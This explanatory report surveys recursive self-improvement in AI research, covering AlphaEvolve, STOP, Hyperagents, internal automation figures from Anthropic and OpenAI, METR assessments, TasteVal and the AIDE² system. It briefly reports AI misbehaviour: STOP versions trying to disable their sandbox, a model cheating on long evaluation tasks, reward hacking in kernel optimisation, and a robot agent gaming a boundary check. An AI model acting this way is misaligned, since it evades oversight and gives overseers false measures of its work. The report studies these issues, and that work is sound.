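AlphaEvolve looks for better computer programs by having Gemini models rewrite them many times. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). An engineer first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version automatically. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from an archive of earlier versions and puts it into a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores.
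2. A Gemini model proposes a change to the code. A small, fast model supplies many of the proposals, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the new program. It can begin with quick tests and save the expensive ones for programs that pass.
4. The program enters the archive with its scores. The archive keeps some unusual programs as well as the best ones, so that later rounds have different ideas to build on.

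Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines. Each job needs some processing power and some memory, and a machine that runs out of one can't use what it has left of the other. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for matching jobs to machines, and the formula recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Engineers can also read the formula to see why a job went to a particular machine, which would be much harder with a neural network.

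AlphaEvolve also cut the training time of Gemini itself by 1%. It found better ways to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that fit the chip, which made one important kernel 23% faster on average. Making a kernel 1.23 times as fast removes about 19% of its running time, so by the formula used earlier for CUDA Agent, a 1% overall saving means that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training run.

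Google has built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into the next generation of the TPU, its own AI chip, according to 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. One method it discovered multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

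These results form a loop, because Gemini drives AlphaEvolve and AlphaEvolve makes Gemini cheaper to train. But Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each turn of the loop takes months, since a better AlphaEvolve has to wait for the next Gemini. Engineers also choose each problem and write each evaluator, so the system is AI R&D automation at level 1 of the five-level scale. Its main advantage over the university systems is that Google tested the results in its own data centres and on its largest models.

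### STOP and Hyperagents

AlphaEvolve's search procedure stays the same however many programs it improves. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft had already tried to change that part in 2023 with STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues began with a simple improver, a program that asks a language model for several better versions of some code and returns the best one. They scored an improver I by what it does for other programs:

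û(I) = the average of u(I(u, s)) over a set of tasks

Here s is a starting program for a task, u is the function that scores solutions, and I(u, s) is the program that the improver returns. The improver then works on its own code, with û as the score to raise:

I(t) = I(t−1) applied to û and I(t−1)

Suppose the first improver raises a set of programs to an average score of 60%. It then rewrites itself, and the new version, which raises the same programs to 65%, makes the next rewrite. With GPT-4, STOP rediscovered standard search methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good solutions. Some of its versions also tried to switch off the sandbox, the restricted environment where the code was supposed to run. Zelikman and colleagues did not regard STOP as full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changed.

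Meta's Hyperagents, from 2026, applies a similar idea to whole agents. Jenny Zhang and colleagues at Meta, the University of British Columbia and other universities started from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which relies on agents getting better at editing themselves as they get better at coding. Getting better at reviewing papers doesn't help an agent edit itself in the same way. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also can't edit the handwritten procedure that decides what to change next.

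A hyperagent combines a task agent with a meta agent that can edit both the task agent and itself. In each round, the system takes a hyperagent from an archive, lets its meta agent make changes, and tests and stores the result. In the main experiments, people still set the tests and the rule for choosing which hyperagent to build on.

The score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.71 on unseen papers. This exaggerates the improvement. Guessing would get many papers right, so an agent that scored 0 can't have been giving usable verdicts. The score for writing reward functions to train a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. Some agents added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked, although nobody had told them to.

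Another experiment comes close to the "ignition" test, which fairly compares old and new improvers. Zhang and colleagues gave a new task to meta agents that had developed on paper reviews and robotics: improving an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, they raised its score by 0.63, far more than the original meta agent did, so the changes had made them better improvers in general. There is therefore a good case that Hyperagents meets the structural form of level 5, and some evidence that it meets the effective form. The experiment doesn't show that such gains continue over many generations, and the underlying language model stayed fixed, which limits how much the agents can improve.

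### Anthropic's figures on its own work

Companies have less reason to publish methods that help them build their next model, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to report. The fullest account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which uses internal company data.

| Measure | Result | How Anthropic defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | More than 80%, May 2026 | Share of lines added to the company's main codebase |
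| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level, second quarter of 2026 | Lines added per day by a typical engineer |
| Output per researcher | About 4 times, March 2026 | Median of 130 employees' own estimates, compared with having no AI |
| Success on open-ended coding tasks | 76%, May 2026 | Sessions that needed no correction, as judged by Claude |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 52 times, April 2026 | Average for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with the starting code |

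The figure for Claude's share of the code is probably too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include files that software generated automatically. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

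The 52-times speed-up comes from a test in which Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Using the same test makes the comparison between models fair, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Google's 1% saving on Gemini is a better guide to how much one improvement helps when experts have already tuned the code.

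### From productivity to progress

The employees' estimate has the largest implications of these figures but the weakest evidence behind it. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

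Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much faster the models improve, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes that estimate. Redwood guesses that speeding up researchers' work about five times would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would come close to doubling the pace, and the post treats this as a reason to doubt the fourfold figure.

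In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than people's own estimates, but the study was a pilot with a single task. It also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

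### Can Claude choose what to do next?

Anthropic says people are still much better than Claude at choosing goals. It also reports two experiments on how far Claude can direct research once it has a goal.

In the first, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measures how much of a gap they closed:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

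The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's score on its own and the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, a result of 70% would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

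For the second experiment, Anthropic picked 129 real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude was given each session up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, compared the suggestion with what the researcher did. The model's suggestion won 51% of the time with Opus 4.5 and 64% with Mythos Preview. Picking sessions where the researcher had chosen badly favoured the models. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, they won only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often catch a researcher's mistake, but the results don't show that it has better judgment than the researcher.

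### What "Claude leads 26%" means

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes regular measurements of how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. It reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will publish updates regularly.

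The figure uses the AL0 to AL5 scale from the research group Epoch AI, which is separate from the five-level scale. At AL3, people and AI collaborate. At AL4, AI leads. A person sets a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work, and the person supervises and makes the final decision. At AL5, AI works entirely alone. As 吕 explains, an engineer might give Claude a report that a data pipeline failed overnight and tell it to fix the problem. Claude then reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a fix, and reruns the pipeline. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

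IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 task types. Claude investigated how staff do each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

This method has several weaknesses:

- The line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective, as Anthropic admits, and a Claude model draws it.
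- The number counts work above a threshold. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could move them all over the line within a few months.
- A quarter of the work is not a quarter of the progress. One decision about what to train can matter more than hundreds of pipeline repairs.
- The tasks come from private records, so nobody outside the company can repeat the sorting.

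The rise from under 1% is too large to be explained by small classification errors, so Claude almost certainly does much more of the work with little direction than it did in February. The exact level is much less certain, and another company could get a different figure for the same work. Anthropic says comparing laboratories requires a common method and outside checks. Zhipu's Tang Jie described similar internal use in the same week, saying that an agent running on GLM-5.3 did most of the work of adapting a smaller model to Chinese chips. Without a shared measure, that claim can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

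According to 吕, about 30,000 agents work on research and engineering inside Anthropic at any moment. They made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety research. Safety work often needs less computing power than training a large model, so this share doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort.

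### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic with access to private data, so its conclusions carry more weight than the company's own. According to the educational site Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace. That is a large effect for a whole company, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where success is hard to measure.

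Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that the details could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it lists what it had to leave out. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

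In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed with Anthropic on one point, thinking it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy.

### OpenAI's research intern and RSI Index

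In October 2025, OpenAI announced goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. 吕 reports that the company said in early September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. The intern still has trouble deciding what to work on, and people often have to step in on tasks that take more than about four hours. "Intern" is a fair name for such a system, but it is not a technical standard, and OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the goal.

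OpenAI also has a numerical measure, the RSI Index. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes it as an internal set of tasks based on real AI research. The tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up kernels, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 57.9%. These are combined scores on the tasks, so Sol's result doesn't mean that AI does 57.9% of OpenAI's research. Nor can it be compared with Anthropic's 26%, which measures how staff work rather than how well a model does on a test. The tasks are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can run them on Claude or a Chinese model.

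Despite its name, the index measures skills that recursive self-improvement would need, and a model can score well without ever changing itself. The closest example of the real process is Sol's post-training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly vague instruction. Post-training turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant, so Sol did a real part of building a commercial model. But Luna is weaker than Sol, and training a successor better than itself would be a harder test for a model.

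OpenAI's formal safety assessment is more cautious than the index might suggest. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that no model in the family reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, defined as the equivalent of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. METR also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend, because its own measurement was too imprecise to help much. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time, but Sol cheated on so many of the long tasks that the estimate of 71 hours had a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these results do not show its current limit.

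### TasteVal

Anthropic and OpenAI both find that AI is weakest at deciding what to do, and an outside benchmark has now measured part of that skill. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compare AI models with human experts on "experimental research taste", their term for skill at designing experiments and learning from the results. The eight tasks include choosing training data, training a language model, and making a model resistant to hostile prompts.

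A good experimenter could do badly on such tasks because of poor coding, so Jaffe and Sherburn separate the two skills. The "Researcher", either the AI model under test or a person, describes an experiment in words. The "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

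The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and none could use AI to design experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard, which is harder to beat than an average expert's attempt.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = chip time the expert needed / chip time the model needed

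The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finished at a certain score after 40 hours and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, the highest of the 20 models. There were only eight tasks, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 is therefore probably faster than the best experts at these tasks, but it could be slightly faster or several times faster. Each attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a person.

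Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident about the trend. Since December 2025, the speed multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two results are compatible because a model can reach the expert's final score much sooner without improving much further afterwards.

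The models also have weaknesses that don't show in the average. The best human experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human submissions contained none either. Of those, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% modified part of one. Forty hours on one chip may not give people or models much chance to develop a new idea.

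The tasks are easier to score than real research at a large laboratory, where a training run can take weeks and people often disagree about what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts never did the tasks with the scoring hidden. Still, the result suggests that part of the models' advantage comes from having a clear score to improve.

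TasteVal also gives people the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose one. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer, because models have to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, in 92 pairs that experienced researchers have already judged. Other researchers agree with those judgments about 77% of the time and AI models about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would succeed. Even so, models seem much further behind human researchers at choosing a problem than at working on one.

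Three of the 20 models in TasteVal, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5, are Chinese. Jaffe and Sherburn left them out of the trend because it includes only models that were at the frontier when released. Their exclusion is modest evidence of an American lead in the models that do the research, which is a separate matter from how many papers each country publishes.

### Companies founded to pursue RSI

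Some investors are now funding new companies built around recursive self-improvement, such as Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop. The founders of Recursive Superintelligence include Richard Socher, a former chief scientist of Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, who led research on open-ended learning at Google DeepMind. Press reports in the spring of 2026 said the company had raised at least $500 million and was valued at at least $4 billion, months after it began. That money can buy a lot of computing, but it reflects the founders' reputations and the size of the possible reward, and isn't evidence that the method works.

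Ricursive Intelligence, a company with a nearly identical name, has a narrower plan. It aims to have AI design better AI chips, which would then be used to train better AI. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, earlier worked at Google on using AI to lay out Google's chips. The company raised $300 million in January 2026, also at a valuation of about $4 billion. Google has begun the same loop with AlphaEvolve and the TPU. This loop is slower than one made only of software, because each round has to wait for a factory to make the chips.

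## Whether publishing more means being ahead

China probably publishes at least as many papers on self-improvement as the United States, although nobody has made a proper count. Whether that puts it ahead depends on what the papers prove, how much each country's laboratories leave unpublished, and who has the chips and the people to use these methods on large models.

### What the papers test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked whether papers on recursive self-improvement (RSI) contain the experiments their claims require. They searched arXiv titles and abstracts for the phrase and close variants, up to 17 October 2026, and found 173 papers, 106 of them posted since the start of September. Of the 173, 114 reported the results of running an improvement loop, and 90 described their own system as RSI. The table covers those 90. (The survey of 1,250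 papers is by a different Chen.)

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Papers that report it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Tests on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up over the rounds | Separate tests after successive rounds | 27 of the 45 that claim it |
| The loop works repeatedly | At least two complete runs, each with separate tests | 20 of 90 |
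| The improver itself got better | Old and new improvers compared from the same start, on the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claim it |

The last row concerns the recursion itself, which a rising benchmark score doesn't measure. Suppose an early improver adds 0.1 points to a system that is hard to improve, and a later improver adds 0.8 to an easier one. The later improver looks eight times as good, even if the two would have done equally well with the same system. In an ordinary run the system and its improver change together, so a longer run doesn't show whether the improver got better or the system was easier to improve. The ignition test avoids this by giving both improvers the same starting system.

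One of the four papers that did this, on a system called MetaRSI, made two copies of a released system. It improved one copy with the original improver and the other with the updated one. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Another of the four is the 2023 paper on STOP.

Most of the 26 papers report a comparison, nearly always favouring the new method, but it usually answers a different question. Seven papers compare a whole run in which the improver can change with one in which it can't. This shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile, but the improvers in the two runs are soon working on different systems. The audit also rejects the transfer experiment in Hyperagents, because both the task agent and the agent that edits it were moved to the new problem. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from starting with a better task agent, which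 weakens the case that Hyperagents passes the ignition test.

A system can also score well in development and still fail completely. In one robotics project, the loop accepted a new skill only after it passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a separate task, yet the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. The checking program used a spherical boundary to decide whether the robot had reached its target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface. In a self-play study, the share of a model's answers accepted by its own judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%.

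The audit has its own weaknesses, because a language model did most of the first reading. A person independently checked a random sample of 30 papers, and a third reader settled the disagreements. The model's entries matched the final ones only 81% of the time, and its mistakes tended to make the papers look better than they were. Among the RSI papers in the checked sample, 45% tested the final system on independent tasks, compared with 60% in the full count, and 14% tested repeated runs, compared with 22%. The figure of four in 26 is more reliable, because a separate coder examined all of those comparisons.

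Chen and colleagues don't divide the papers by country, so their audit can't show which country has better evidence. But it does show that a raw count of papers would mean little. By that count, a country with 50 papers that each report a higher final score would rank far above a country with the only four that test the recursion. The lack of an experiment doesn't mean it would have failed, and many of these teams may have skipped repeated runs because they couldn't afford them.

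### AIDE² and its seven changes

AIDE², the system whose outer agent rewrites an inner research agent, is useful here because its developers ran most of the tests that the audit asks for. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, gave the inner agent problems in machine-learning engineering, heuristic algorithms and the design of agent harnesses. For each problem, the agent gets some working code and a fixed amount of money. It edits the code, watches a public score, and hands in one solution when the money runs out. The system then grades the agent on data it has never seen:

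g(a) = the average private score of agent a's solutions over all the tasks

The outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best one. The rewrite replaces that version only if it scores higher. Every version has the same budget, so an agent can't raise its grade by using a larger budget.

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing AIDE-human's score of 0.749. AIDE-human is a production agent that engineers had developed over two years.

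Seven accepted changes sounds like a lot, but luck alone would produce several. If no rewrite were any better than the original and the grades differed only by random error, some would still set a new record by chance. The second version has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. Chen and colleagues work out the expected number of acceptances for 99 useless proposals:

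1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

AIDE² accepted two changes in one further run and four in another, so the number of changes is weak evidence. The case for AIDE² depends on tests that played no part in selecting the changes.

Srikanth and colleagues used four such benchmarks, and the final agent matched or beat AIDE-human on all of them. Three resembled the original tasks. The fourth asked the agents to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. On that benchmark, both evolved agents they tested found the same kind of change in all three attempts, while the original agent and AIDE-human each found a comparable solution at most once. However, an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

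The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so it could spend its whole budget refining one idea. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries its best solution under a different strategy. It also reads a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more money for experiments. A rule added to avoid lucky high scores never changed which solution the agent chose.

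The evolved agents also cheated less. Srikanth and colleagues had them optimize GPU kernels for an isolated speed test, then put the kernels into real training programs to see whether the speedup remained. Reward hacking fell from 55% of cases with the starting agent to 32% with the evolved agents, compared with 39% for AIDE-human. There were only 38 cases, so the difference from AIDE-human is three cases, but the drop from the starting agent is larger. During the main run, AIDE² also repaired a faulty scoring script that it could have exploited.

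AIDE² is at level 2 of the five-level scale because, in the main run, AIDE-human did all the rewriting and the new agents were only what it rewrote. Huxiu's November survey instead describes each accepted agent as taking over the next round of research. To test whether an evolved agent was also better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues put the version from step 47 in the outer role and compared it with AIDE-human. Both started from the same inner agent and completed three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for AIDE-human, which Srikanth's team calls inconclusive.

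AIDE² is hard to assign to a country. All five authors list the company Weco AI as their affiliation, and the paper gives no city. A company profile accompanying the conference talk *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (Jiang, 2026) gives the year of incorporation, 2023, but no office location. Weco's chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang, was a doctoral student at University College London, but that doesn't show where the team works now. In a careful count, the paper would go under "country unknown". The agents ran on American models, Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer role and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one.

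### What companies keep to themselves

A paper count measures the work that laboratories choose to publish. If a laboratory produces N results and publishes a share q of them, outsiders see

P = q × N

If one country's laboratories publish 80 results, which is 80% of their work, and another's publish 40, which is 20% of theirs, the first group has produced 100 results and the second 200. Nobody knows what share of its results any of these companies publishes, and the share probably differs by subject. A company has much more reason to hide a method that makes its next model cheaper than a clever method for a small benchmark.

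American companies withhold many of the details that would settle the comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and both Anthropic's list of work tasks and OpenAI's RSI Index are private. Outsiders also tend to hear about changes after they have happened. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Claude's share of Anthropic's new code had risen from less than 5% to 80% before the company published the figure.

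Researchers inside a laboratory can use a new model before anyone else. On a blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a chart of OpenAI's internal spending, in which the median researcher's AI use rose from roughly $150 a day in early July to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI was already doing research with Astra while the public could compare only older models. The spending figures don't show how much the research improved.

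However, a company that publishes nothing may be hiding a lot of progress or have none worth showing, and outsiders need other evidence to tell which. In Anthropic's case, they have METR's assessment from inside the company. Even disclosed figures can mislead without context. According to Huxiu, AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of code changes go through with little human involvement.

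It isn't clear whether Chinese companies also became less open in 2026. There seems to be no yearly count of their releases, but most of the examples suggest they didn't. Tencent released Hy4's weights and described Terminal-RSI in detail, ByteDance published its method for CUDA Agent, and much of the academic work starts from Alibaba's Qwen models.

Chinese companies are generally more open with their models and methods than the leading American ones, but they have published less about how far AI has taken over their own research. Tencent and Zhipu have each described AI doing some of their development work, but no Chinese company appears to have published a company-wide figure comparable to Anthropic's 26%.

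### Computing power and the cost of repetition

The most useful estimate of each country's computing power, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), is already old. It placed about 75% of the capacity in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and both countries have built a great deal since, so the five-to-one ratio may well have changed. The size of the US lead is much less certain than the fact that the US is ahead.

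The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, along with the equipment needed to make them, and has revised the rules several times. Nvidia designed the H20, the chip on which ByteDance timed its CUDA Agent kernels, to stay within an earlier version of the limits. Chinese companies can still do serious research on such chips. The restrictions matter most when they have to repeat a large experiment many times, and self-improvement is almost entirely repetition. The cost of a loop is roughly

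cost = R × N × T × k × b

where R is the number of complete runs, N the number of candidate versions in each, T the number of test tasks, k the number of attempts at each task and b the cost of one attempt. With imaginary but modest figures of 100 candidates, 20 tasks, three attempts and $5 an attempt, a single run costs $30,000. Five runs, to see whether the result repeats, cost $150,000. If each candidate is a newly trained model instead of a new harness, every one of the 100 also needs its own training run.

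A laboratory with half the chips has to halve one of these numbers. It will probably cut R first, because a paper can report a higher score from a single run. It is also likely to cut the comparison of old and new improvers. In AIDE², that comparison took 300 steps, three times as many as the main run, and was still inconclusive. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many runs. A shortage of chips can therefore leave the number of papers almost unchanged while preventing the experiments that would show whether the recursion works.

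Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that Chinese companies use most of their computing power to deliver current projects, while companies like OpenAI have plenty left to explore future designs (Geopolitechs, *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*). The Chinese researchers behind the five-level scale also treat computing power as a constraint (IBTimes UK, *'The Last AI Built by Humans'*, 2026).

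New American companies can rent the computing power they need. In July, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive Superintelligence had signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its automated research on Amazon's cloud. The deal gives some idea of how much computing power such research needs.

Better methods can make up for some of the difference. Checking uses most of the computing in a typical loop, so methods that need less of it are very useful to a laboratory short of chips. Huxiu describes ELITE, a system from November 2026 that compares the candidates' code, picks out changes that work together, and merges them, instead of running every candidate on the full set of tasks. ELITE raised a coding agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, from 60.0% to 85.6%. An established method reached 88.3% but took about 3.2 times as long. For many laboratories, the time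 saved would be worth the slightly lower score, although ELITE still needed an outside test to confirm the final score.

### AscendGYM and Huawei's chips

China can also get around the export controls by using its own chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend line. Programmers have had far less time to write and tune software for these chips than for Nvidia's. Whoever writes a kernel for Ascend has to decide how data moves through the chip's memory, how to split each calculation into pieces, and how to keep two kinds of processing unit busy at once. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose contact address is at Huawei, adds that each new family of models needs new kernels, faster than people can write them by hand. An AI that wrote good Ascend kernels would in effect give China more computing power from the chips it already has.

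*AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, tests how close current agents come to this. The team recorded which kernels take up the most time in real training and use of language models, and chose 48 of them. The agent has to speed up a kernel that already works, which is closer to what an engineer at an AI company does than writing a new one, the task in CANN Bench and similar tests. For each attempt, the system compiles the code, checks its output against a trusted version run on an ordinary processor, times it on an Ascend chip, and sends the results back to the agent.

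The main score rewards speed and penalises agents that take a long time to find it:

score = 100 log₂ S − 50 × Σ (B/Bmax) × Δg

S is the final speed-up, and doubling the speed earns 100 points before the penalty. The sum covers each improvement the agent finds. Δg is the size of that improvement, measured in doublings of speed, B is the number of tokens the agent had used when it found it, and Bmax is the whole token budget. An agent that doubles a kernel's speed after using a fifth of its budget gets 100 − 50 × 0.2 = 90 points, while one that needs the whole budget gets 50.

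So far the team has published results for the 17 easiest kernels, and even on these, about 70% of the combinations of model and harness averaged a speed-up of less than 1.2 times. Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness and GPT-5.6 in the Codex harness each sped up all 17, and Opus more than doubled the speed of seven. The harness also made a large difference, with GPT-5.6 averaging a speed-up of about 1.69 times in Codex but only 1.05 times in Claude Code.

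One of the 48 kernels takes up 8.77% of the computing time in a small Qwen model, so by the formula used for CUDA Agent, doubling the kernel's speed would make the model only about 5% faster. To make up for a large shortage of chips, agents would need to improve many kernels, including the harder ones the team has not yet reported on.

The Chinese and American efforts also overlap. *AscendGYM* is a Chinese benchmark for Chinese chips, but its strongest examples come from American models. Chinese laboratories, however, now use Ascend chips for more than experiments. SLAI T-Rex, an earlier project with some of the same researchers, used a large Huawei system to post-train the DeepSeek-V4 models.

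### People, and how far behind Chinese models are

Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that companies leave out of their papers, such as which ideas failed and which results held up at larger scale. The best-known recent move between American and Chinese laboratories is Yao Shunyu's from OpenAI to Tencent. Yao knows firsthand how a leading American laboratory chooses its experiments, but hiring him didn't give Tencent access to OpenAI's chips.

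One famous move is weak evidence of the overall flow of researchers. The figures from the Paulson Institute and the Carnegie Endowment cover AI researchers in general. No figures seem to exist for researchers who work on self-improvement, or for moves in either direction during 2026.

Collaboration is better documented, because author lists show it. *Absolute Zero* and *Frontis-MA1* both have co-authors at American universities. Two R-Zero authors later worked on Terminal-RSI, so experience from a project at Tencent's Seattle laboratory reached the company's main research group, whether or not anyone moved between countries.

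The gap between the countries' best models is a more direct test of leadership than papers or careers. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. At the Beijing summit, Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed". Geopolitechs presents this as a response to excitement about China's open models. The remark carries some weight because Tang had just taken Zhipu public and had little to gain from talking down Chinese AI. But it is 11 months old, and both countries have released much stronger models since.

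Yao made the best case for the other side at the same event. He argued that Chinese teams catch up quickly once somebody has shown that an approach works, and sometimes do it better, as they did in electric cars and other manufacturing. Self-improvement might suit them particularly well. Its basic methods are public, many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a shortage of chips forces teams to make their software more efficient, as Lin pointed out. CUDA Agent, which overtook Claude and Gemini at writing kernels, fits the argument. University researchers also have more computing power than they once did. Tang recalled that many professors at Tsinghua used to have no GPUs, and put industry's advantage over universities at about ten times, down from a thousand.

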